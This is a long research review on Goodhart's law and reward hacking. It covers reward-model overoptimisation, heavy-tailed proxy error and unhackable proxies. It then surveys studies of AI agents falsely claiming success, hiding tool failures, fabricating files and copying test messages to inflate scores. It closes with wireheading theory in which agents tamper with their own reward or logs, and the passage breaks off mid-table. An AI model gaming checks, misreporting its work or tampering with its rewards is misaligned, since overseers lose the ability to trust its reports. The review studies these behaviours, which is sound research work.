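Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where an intervention can break the relation between a proxy and an outcome. The first is a shared cause of both. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, pupils may improve on two different tests, but a score on one becomes a worse guide to the score on the other. The second is a step between the outcome and the proxy. Suppose a clinic sends a summary letter to every patient who sees a doctor, and counts the letters to estimate how many people received care. An agent that sends the letter to everyone with an appointment will raise the count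 and make it useless as an estimate. The third is the proxy itself, as when a teacher changes the grades.

This can happen even to someone who understood the original relation perfectly. In another of their examples, building many windmills in a windy place may slow the wind there.

In a causal failure, the proxy predicts the outcome among patients the clinic only observes, but an action that raises the proxy doesn't raise the outcome. A randomised trial of the action will reveal this.

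### Adversarial: somebody gains from the gap

The adversarial kind involves another party with its own goal. Suppose the company that runs the clinic's agent receives a fee from a health authority for each attendance. The agent starts splitting half-hour visits into two fifteen-minute appointments, so the same care now counts as two attendances. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story they treat as doubtful, in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill.

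Even without a payment, the company can tune its system to do well on confirmations if it knows that the clinic will use them to compare several messaging systems.

The sign of this failure is that the proxy stops tracking the goal after people learn how it will be used, and its errors favour those with a stake in the result. A measure that the company doesn't know about may stay accurate for longer. In this example, counting different patients would expose the split visits. The adversary may also be the agent being graded, particularly if it can influence its own score.

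### How far one can push a reward model

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of what happens as optimisation increases. They studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person will prefer and then use to score a language model's output. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies.

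The researchers optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy π₀ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

Here π(*y*) is the new policy's probability of giving answer *y*. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new policy often gives answers that were once very rare. With *d* = √KL, the gain in the gold score closely followed

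Best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-*n* gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

If the errors were purely regressional, with normal distributions, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the observed fall to extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better from data in which they usually are. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't isolate it experimentally.

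Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They used models from the GPT-3 family, which they thought were too weak for adversarial strategies, and advised caution in extrapolating from their results.

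Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the quantity that the 2022 formulas handled least well, which is the amount of preference data. They model the choice of an answer as picking from normally distributed qualities with the help of *M* comparisons, and prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, and *p* is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The gain is limited by either the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the amount of data, whichever is smaller. A developer with more data should therefore allow more divergence, but only in proportion to that logarithm.

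They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √log *M* explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, while curves based on *M* or √*M* fitted much worse. A curve based on log *M* did about as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the gain is proportional to √log *M*, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the gain by about 40%, and doubling the data again adds less than 3%.

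This work supports the early square-root rise and revises the advice on where to stop optimising. It doesn't retest the 2022 reinforcement-learning curve, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy. They also used no human preferences. Their theory explains a ceiling on quality but not a fall in it, because the proxy in their proof is the expected quality given the data, which already corrects for errors that happen to raise an answer's score.

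### Why a penalty fails when errors have heavy tails

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the proxy score during training, proportional to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. This works only if very large errors in the proxy score are rare enough.

Suppose a judge model scores the agent's draft reminders, and the scores follow a power law, with a 1/*t*² chance of a score above *t*. The average score is 2, but one draft in a million scores above 1,000, and one in ten billion scores above 100,000. These huge scores are errors, and the drafts that receive them bring in no more patients than any others. A new policy can generate nearly all its messages with the starting policy and take the rest from the drafts with the most extreme scores.

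| Policy | KL divergence | Average score, power law | Gain if scores were normal, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1% of messages from the top millionth | 0.08 | 22 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% of messages from the top ten-billionth | 0.015 | 202 | 0.007 |

Under the power law, the last policy scores nine times as high as the one above it, yet is closer to the starting policy. Going further into the tail can make the score arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small while attendance stays the same, so no multiple of the penalty is big enough to prevent this.

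The reason is that taking a share *ε* of messages from the top fraction *q* costs at most *ε* log(1/*q*) in divergence. With a power law, log(1/*q*) grows only like log *t*, while the gain in score grows like *t*. With normal scores, log(1/*q*) grows like *t*², so the penalty wins. Kwa and colleagues put the general conclusion in the title of their 2024 paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart: regularizing RLHF with KL divergence does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward misspecification*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

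The clinic's loss would not be catastrophic, because the policy in the middle row changes only 1% of the messages. Even if every changed message kept its recipient away, attendance would fall by at most 1 percentage point. The clinic misses the improvement it hoped for and gets a greatly inflated score. The danger is greater where a single rare action can do unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find a worse case, in which the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's and, among the top scores, a higher score goes with a worse outcome. With normally distributed error, they find only a very weak effect.

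It is hard to tell from a sample whether a proxy's error has normal or heavy tails, because a thousand drafts will almost never include the one in ten billion with an extreme error. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores grew roughly in line with √KL, as they would with normal tails, so their reward models probably didn't have heavy-tailed error over the range they tested. Capping the proxy score is a simple precaution because it limits how much a draft can gain from an extreme error.

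### Unhackable proxies and when to stop

It is almost impossible to choose a proxy that can't mislead when the agent may use any policy, including ones that randomise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a setting with finitely many situations and actions. It calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy's average while lowering the average true reward. In this setting, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

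The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward therefore has a direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two rewards share the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

Their example is a cleaning robot. An attic, a bedroom and a kitchen are each worth 1 when clean, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the proxy is unhackable, because cleaning more of the counted rooms never lowers the total value. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, nine times in ten. It scores 0.9 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.9. A second policy cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time. It scores only 0.5 on the proxy but has a true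 value of 1.5. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy score but lowers the true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies allows at least one unhackable pair that isn't trivial in this way. Such pairs can be fragile. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable as long as the robot can't randomise. Raising the kitchen's value from 2 to 3 makes the proxy hackable, because it still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

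The theorem proves that a harmful step exists, but training may not take it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy causes harm. They generated small simulated worlds, drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random, and optimised the proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they drew the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems.

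In one geometric explanation, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and optimising pushes the policy across this solid in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, both rewards usually rise at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

This suggests a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the developer knows that the two reward directions are at most 30° apart. Any step within 60° of the proxy's direction is then within 90° of the true reward's direction, so it can't lower the true reward. Training should stop when every remaining step is more than 60° from the proxy's direction. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average because it has to allow for the worst true reward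 that fits the bound. The rule also requires a bound on the angle, which the clinic could estimate only by measuring true outcomes under several policies.

### A model in which hacking is inevitable

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) claim more broadly that any optimised agent will neglect the qualities its evaluation leaves out. They adapt an economic model in which employees put their effort into the duties their employer measures.

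In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns. A share λ of its motivation comes from the evaluation, and the rest from the intended outcome. Suppose the clinic cares equally about clear reminders, which it scores, and careful answers to patients' questions, which it doesn't. If λ is one half and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent spends 80% of its effort on reminders and 20% on answers. This gives the clinic about 5% less total quality than the even split it would have wanted.

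Wang and Huang prove this neglect within the model. Their proof that the outcome is strictly worse also requires every quality to get some effort. If the agent would have put all its effort into the measured quality anyway, measuring it does no damage. The conclusion is less general than it sounds because, besides their five "minimal" axioms, they assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximising this particular mixture.

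Their second result is that adding tools drives the measured share of qualities toward zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the number of qualities that matter. That number grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, because each pair of tools may interact. This result follows from their assumptions, but they also claim that the distortion must grow, which doesn't follow. With 100 qualities, one of them measured, and everything else as in the clinic example, the loss is about 0.5%, because the agent still treats the 99 unmeasured qualities alike. If the measured quality instead has 100 times the reward weight, the loss is about 80%. The effect of adding tools therefore depends on how the reward weight changes, which their proof doesn't establish.

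Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability an agent will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that more capability could then make the outcome worse. They have only a partial argument for this and report no experiments, but they propose testing their result about tools by giving the same model more tools and seeing whether the unmeasured qualities decline.

### When optimising a proxy improves the outcome

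A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target, although people sometimes quote Goodhart's law as if it always became worthless. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that counting regressional error as a form of the law makes the term very broad. The objection has some merit, because regressional error inflates expectations without making the choice a bad one. Suppose the true effects of the clinic's ten wordings vary around 5 points with a standard deviation of 1.9, the same as the error. The best-looking wording will show an effect of about 9.1 points and actually deliver about 7.1. That is 2 points less than the clinic expected, but still 2 points more than a wording picked at random would deliver on average.

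The experimental results are consistent with this. Karwowski and colleagues saw no fall in about four-fifths of their cases, and the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured rose before they fell. How many results count as failures also depends on what the optimised policy is compared with. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as occurring only when the optimised policy does worse than the policy it started from. By the best-of-*n* formula, that happens only beyond four times the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks. This weaker standard is also easier to meet. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking in this sense, whereas Skalse and colleagues' standard is almost unattainable. A developer can use the starting policy as the comparison when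 deciding whether to optimise at all, but needs the peak to decide when to stop.

Optimising a proxy is likely to improve the outcome if the options resemble those already used to check the proxy, and if the agent can raise the proxy only in ways that also raise the outcome. The proxy's errors should also have no enormous outliers, and nobody who can influence the proxy should gain from a false reading. A clinic can meet all of these conditions when it uses attendance in a randomised trial to choose among ten reminders written by its own staff. A developer who trains an agent for months on a judge model's score will find them much harder to meet, because the agent keeps producing untested messages and may find new ways to raise the score without improving the outcome.

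## How accurate AI systems are about their own success

An agent can be wrong about its own work even when nobody trains it on its grades or uses them to pick its next action. Suppose the clinic's agent tells patient 731 that it has moved her appointment to Friday, but the booking system still shows Tuesday. This is a *false success*, a claim to have completed a task that doesn't match the state of the environment. Checking for one is much easier than establishing whether a message caused a visit, because anyone with access to the booking system can do it in seconds. Researchers can therefore count false successes across thousands of runs, which helps a manager judge how far to trust an agent when it reports that a task is done.

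### Comparing claims with a database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) makes this comparison for two collections of simulated tasks. In the first, tau2-bench, an agent does customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company, talking to a simulated customer and using tools that change a database. A program then checks whether the database ended up as the task required. Advani used 9,876 published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The program passed 8,146 and failed 1,730.

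The program doesn't record what the agent claimed, so Advani searched the last message of each failed run for certain phrases. "Successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, while "I'm unable to" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. The search found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in the shop tasks and 3% in the phone company tasks.

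In the second collection, AppWorld, coding agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a database field, so its claim needs no interpretation. Advani found 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

### What the percentages are percentages of

These figures are shares of failures, not the chance that a report is false. The 616 false successes in tau2-bench are 36% of the failures but only 6% of all runs. If the agents also claimed success in every run that succeeded, about 7% of their success claims were false. If every ambiguous message was also a false claim, the figure rises to about 11%.

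A manager who reads "done" needs to know how often success claims are false. According to the counts in Advani's appendix, the two agent designs analyzed on AppWorld wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims, or 71%, were false. They wrote "fail" 454 times and were right every time.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) tests newer models as agents that write code to make robots handle objects, then report whether they succeeded. Each system made 75 attempts. The counts allow the same calculation for a system built on OpenAI's Astra and two built on Anthropic's Opus models.

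| Test | False successes as a share of failures | Of all runs | Of success claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, eight models | 36% | 6% | about 7% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 76% of those with a status | 41% | 71% |
| CodeActionBench, Astra | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| CodeActionBench, two Opus systems | 34% and 27% | 17% and 15% | 27% and 27% |

The robot figures are rough because they are based on only 3, 13 and 11 false claims. They also exclude attempts that reached a budget limit before the agent gave its verdict.

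How much the manager can learn from an agent's claim of success depends on how often the agent succeeds anyway. In tau2-bench, about 82% of runs succeeded, and a success claim raised the probability of success to about 93%. In AppWorld, 24% of the runs with a status succeeded, and a success claim raised the probability only to 29%. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average independent score, was about 6 percentage points in tau2-bench and 58 in AppWorld.

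False successes in tau2-bench also varied widely by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani read that reasoning and found that it tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. This shows that long reasoning can't replace checking the database, though one model isn't enough to show that reasoning makes a model's reports less accurate.

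### How far the counts can be trusted

The phone company tasks suggest that agents may report more honestly when somebody else can check. In these tasks, the simulated customer can also operate the phone and see whether the repair worked. But the tasks produced only 15 false successes, and they mostly involved fixing devices rather than changing bookings and orders. The difference might also come from how the calls end, because handing the customer to a person counts as an honest failure. If stuck agents usually do that, they will look honest whether or not the customer can check the result. Advani treats the effect of a second party as a hypothesis to test in more domains.

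The tau2-bench labels are fairly good for labels made by matching phrases. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of them in a sample of 200 runs, though the sample left out ambiguous cases. A harder problem is that the program grades each task only as a whole. If an agent truthfully says it has cancelled a flight but forgot the refund, the run may be labeled a false success.

The AppWorld figure needs more caution because it comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which newer models have long since overtaken. Advani also left out two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail", and 3,120 runs that ended without any status. The 75.8% is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to conversational customer-service agents, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often a current coding agent makes a false claim.

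### Reports on real coding work

Real work seldom comes with a database of correct answers. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Their later results imply that about a fifth of the individual claims they could settle were unfaithful.

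An unfaithful claim isn't always a false success, because an unsupported statement may turn out to be true. The agent usually hasn't invented the work, either. In one session the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had done all of that, but had uploaded to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still unfinished. In another session, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and said it should start normally, but it hung when the developer tried it.

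Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated success. Resolving a challenged report took a median of three more messages from the developer and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. The sample over-represents mistakes that people noticed, so subtler ones may be more common than it suggests.

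In a 2026 measurement of 8,600 coding sessions, many of them also from SWE-chat, a judge model (a language model that grades the work) found severe overselling in only 1.8% of sessions. Overselling counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going into live use, or was blatant, such as inventing test results. The researchers designed the procedure to avoid false alarms, and they found omissions harder to detect than false statements, so it probably missed some cases. The result is compatible with the 37% figure, which counts reports with any unsupported claim. That larger figure is more useful for deciding whether to reread reports, and the 1.8% for judging the risk of a disaster.

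Both figures describe what agents wrote. A recent proposal is to measure an *apparent-success gap* by scoring the same work twice, once by the sign of success a user would normally check and once by a measure that is harder to fake. For the clinic, this might be the share of patients the agent lists as rescheduled minus the share whose bookings really changed.

A small pilot shows why the second score matters. Four models wrote new examples for a spam filter's instructions and could see the filter's test messages. Copying those messages would raise the filter's test score without making it better at catching spam. Qwen3-coder copied them in 15 of 20 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11 of 20, and they disclosed the copying in only 2 of those 26 runs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 copied none. The pilot didn't measure the gap between the two scores, which would require also running each filter on fresh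 messages.

### Why judge models missed false successes

If the agent's own report isn't enough, the clinic could use another language model to check the log. Advani tested this approach with five judge models and about 300 tau2-bench runs. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with its confidence in that verdict.

The judge was scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, 0.64, when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. It scored no higher than 0.64 when told to check a list of criteria or go through the run step by step. Even with the full task specification, including the expected actions, it reached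 only 0.63.

Much simpler programs did better. They counted words and two-word phrases, and learned from labelled runs which ones tend to accompany false success. They scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they hadn't seen, but about 0.7 when trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, because they had learned the vocabulary of a particular business.

Advani attributes this to judges taking confident language as evidence that the work is finished. All five judges found honest failures more suspicious than false successes, although the agent had failed in both. The agent's wording can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern remained when Advani removed everything the agent had said and left only the customer's requests and the tool results. Agents that claim success may usually have got further with the task, which would make their records look more complete too.

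Two of the comparisons make the simple programs look better than they are. Advani reports that a reviewer who reads only the most suspicious 10% of runs would catch 72% of false successes if a simple program picked the runs, and 13% if the best judge did. But the published figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes in the program's test and about 45% in the judge's. At a rate of 45%, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of the runs can catch only about 22% of the false successes.

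The AppWorld comparison, 0.95 for a simple program against 0.54 for the best judge, has a different flaw. It used only failed runs and asked each method to separate those the agent had reported as successes from those it had reported as failures. A program can do this by predicting the reported status, which can be read directly from the run. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time would score 0.5. Only the tau2-bench result remains valid, with 0.64 for the judges and about 0.83 for the programs, but the programs had labelled examples to learn from and the judges had none.

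None of these judges was a recent model either. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 2,356 claims from the coding reports and let it search the agent's records. When they simply asked it whether a report contained unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. They then had the same model pick out each checkable claim and compare it with the record, using a list of common errors as a guide. With this procedure, it found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of those it flagged were unfaithful.

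So a judge model can be useful if it has to check one claim at a time. This task is easier than Advani's in one respect, because people decided the right answers from the same records that the model read. If a record misrepresents what happened, the judge and the human annotators may make the same mistake.

### When the judge is also the author

If the clinic uses one model both to write reminders and to grade them, the grades may be inflated by *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own output more favourably than it deserves. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading language models could recognise their own text and favoured it, and that models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more.

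A model may grade its own answers highly because they are good, so a high self-grade doesn't prove bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks that ordinary software can mark. One set checks whether answers follow instructions such as "use no commas", and the other tests computer code. Twelve models produced answers and then judged one another's.

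Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as passed. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding tests, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although it was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On the simpler instructions, eleven judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

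A ratio like GPT-5's could come from repeated misunderstandings rather than a preference for the model's own style. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem, it may write code that fails and then approve the code because of the same misunderstanding. The same could happen at the clinic, where an agent that misreads the booking rules will probably misread them again when it checks its work.

Researchers disagree about whether hiding the author's name reduces AI judges' preference for their own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), this preference disappeared under blind evaluation after the analysis controlled for answer quality and each judge's strictness. Labelling identical answers as the judge's own or another model's shifted the scores. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher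 than outside judges did, even without names. Showing the names slightly reduced the effect.

The medical experiment compares each judge with a panel of other models, and the panel can be wrong. A model that prefers a certain treatment will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly, which is consistent without being unfair. The coding experiment avoids this problem because software had already decided which answers failed, so it is stronger evidence that a model is a poor checker of its own mistakes, whatever the cause. The size of the effect may not carry over to other kinds of work. On medical conversations, where Pombal and colleagues also had to use a panel, six judges clearly favoured themselves and four clearly did the opposite.

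### Upward deception

Failures an agent already knows about should be the easiest to report. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents report them, using 200 tasks that an agent could not properly complete. In some, the tool for reading a file was broken or the file lacked the necessary information. In others, the agent had to download a document that didn't exist. The researchers borrowed the term *upward deception* from studies of employees who hide bad news from their bosses.

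When the file reader was broken, the eleven models gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the document didn't exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download in 45% of runs. GPT-5 never did this, though it often created a file and marked the contents as synthetic. GPT-5 also judged all these cases, including its own, so its result should be double-checked.

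Every task here contained an obstacle, so the percentages measure what agents do after hitting one, not how often agents deceive their users in ordinary work.

The word "deception" also covers more here than it does in ordinary speech. The formal definition is

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

where *g* is the user's goal, *R* is the agent's final report and *τ* is the full record of what happened. The function Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent meets the definition whenever its report looks successful and its run was not, so an honest mistake would qualify.

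### Telling a mistake from a lie

If a clinic's AI agent says it has moved an appointment that is still on Tuesday, it may never have seen the booking, or it may have given too little weight to an error message. It may also end every job with "done" out of habit, or it may have known the appointment hadn't moved and hidden this. The agent's statement is the same in every case, so the clinic's manager needs other evidence to identify the cause.

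*Missing observation* is the most innocent explanation. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes agents repairing a database while an outside process, which they couldn't reach, put the fault back about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. Each of those agents had made a test write that happened to succeed before the fault returned. On the normal version of the task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly. Evaluators can recognise this case by reading what the agent had seen before it made the claim, then supplying the missing fact and checking whether the report changes.

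Agents sometimes claim success after receiving evidence that they failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), where agents operate robots, a fresh judge looked only at the final images that the agent had already received. It recognised the failure in 70% of the false claims by Claude Code and 81% of those by Codex, two coding agents. The agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. When the software reported failed individual movements to the agents, the share of failed attempts that ended in a completion claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

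An agent that sees the evidence and overrates its chances is *miscalibrated*. A calibrated agent is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. Suppose the clinic's agent gives 500 patients a 90% chance of attending and 400 come. The agent is overconfident by 10 percentage points, and the clinic can correct for that by reading its "90%" as 80%. This correction works only if the agent's confidence falls when the evidence gets worse. A report of "done" doesn't show how confident the agent is, so testing for miscalibration requires asking for a probability before anyone knows the outcome and comparing many of these forecasts with the results.

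A *learned style* is different because the claim hardly depends on the evidence. The two agent designs that Advani left out of AppWorld wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". Agents of the other two designs sometimes wrote "fail" while running on the same four models, so "success" was just how the first two designs ended a run. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that agents in simulated environments reported success before they had made any progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to stop, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which.

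Guo and colleagues left a broken file in place but removed the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. The share of runs that concealed the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for two others. The agents had learned nothing new about the broken file, so much of the concealment must have come from the required format. In the 2026 conference version, Guo and colleagues also gave agents a tool for reporting failure. Concealment dropped from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

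*Deception* in the ordinary sense requires that an agent had the true information and reported otherwise in order to mislead. The logs that Guo and colleagues publish suggest that agents do contradict information they have. One agent searched a file for the dose of a drug, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. They argue that this differs from a simple hallucination because the agent encountered the obstacle and secretly worked around it. But they also suggest causes that involve no aim to deceive: training favours answers that look complete, and the model receives a tool error as another line of text, which it can easily treat as minor.

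Comparing an agent's reports with and without pressure can help test whether they depend on what the agent stands to gain. *AgentDecept* (2026) pairs 477 tasks that put pressure on the agent, for example through orders from an authority, with matched versions that don't. If an agent reports a failed step honestly without pressure but conceals it under pressure, missing information is an unlikely explanation. However, an order to finish might simply trigger a habit of reporting that the task is finished, whatever the agent stands to gain. *AgentDecept* also uses *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, which can distinguish runs labelled deceptive from others. They detect far fewer deceptive runs when false alarms must be rare, so a clinic could not yet rely on one to conclude that its agent had lied.

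The strongest case would combine several of these signs. The log would show that the agent received evidence of the failure, the agent would write in its reasoning that the job had failed, and its report would change with the incentive while the evidence stayed the same. Few of the false successes in these studies have all three signs. Most show only that the agent's claim was wrong, which is reason enough to check the booking system but doesn't explain why the agent made it.

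## What happens when a self-assigned grade becomes the reward

Suppose the clinic trains its agent on the agent's own log, with a reward of 1 for each patient marked as attended and 0 for each marked as absent. Long before language models could grade their own work, theorists asked whether a capable learner in this position would do better work or falsify the record.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a *delusion box* that sits between an agent and the world. All of the agent's observations pass through the box, and the agent can program it to change them. A reinforcement-learning agent's reward is one of its observations, so the agent can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever.

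Ring and Orseau estimate how sure the agent must be that such a box exists before it will use one. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Ignoring the box is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes perfect rewards in any world without a box. The first amount is larger when

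*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*)

An agent that is doing badly needs less evidence before it switches to using the box. If honest work earns 0.8, the agent will switch by the time it is 83% sure, but if honest work earns only 0.2, 56% is enough.

Agents with other aims have the same weakness. A goal-seeking agent can fake the observations that show it has reached its goal, and an agent that tries to predict its observations can make them trivially predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has faked.

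Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to keep its code intact. The box already gives it the maximum reward, so it only has to protect the program that keeps using the box.

These agents are idealised and have unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

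### When tampering always pays

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) proves a simpler result. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the system can always take some action that brings a measured reward of 1, whatever has happened in the world. Honest work brings at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, which is also less than 1.

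An agent that tampers at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

which is the most that any policy can earn. An agent that works honestly once, and does as well as possible afterwards, earns at most *r* + γ / (1 − γ). Subtracting the second from the first leaves 1 − *r*. If honest work at the clinic earns 0.8, each honest decision costs the agent at least 0.2 in reward.

The proof is sound, so its relevance to a real system depends on its three assumptions.

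Tampering must bring the full reward every time. This condition fails if false entries sometimes reduce the agent's reward, for instance because somebody compares the log with the front desk's list.

False entries gain the agent something only if honest work earns less than the full reward. If the agent could get every patient to attend, *r* would be 1 without them. Honest work rarely earns the full reward on real tasks, though a competent model comes close on single-digit arithmetic.

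The tampering action must also remain available whatever the agent has done before. Suppose instead that the clinic removes the agent after one false entry, so that tampering earns 1 once and nothing afterwards. Honest work that earns *r* per step then has a discounted total of *r* / (1 − γ), which is more than 1 whenever *r* is above 1 − γ, or 0.1 when γ = 0.9. But the threat of removal deters the agent only if the clinic would notice a false entry, so it also gives the agent a reason to hide one.

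Even when all three assumptions hold, the lemma describes the best policy, which training may never find. The agent has to try tampering before a reward can reinforce it. It can easily do so by chance if tampering means writing a higher number where it already writes numbers, but it is much less likely to find and edit a file by chance.

The lemma predicts inflated grades, but not whether the agent will stop working on its answers. In Africa and Ting's self-grading version, the agent produces an answer and a grade, and the reward equals the grade. A good answer graded 1 therefore gets the same reward as nonsense graded 1.

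### An experiment with two small models

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples under one of three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What is the reward? |
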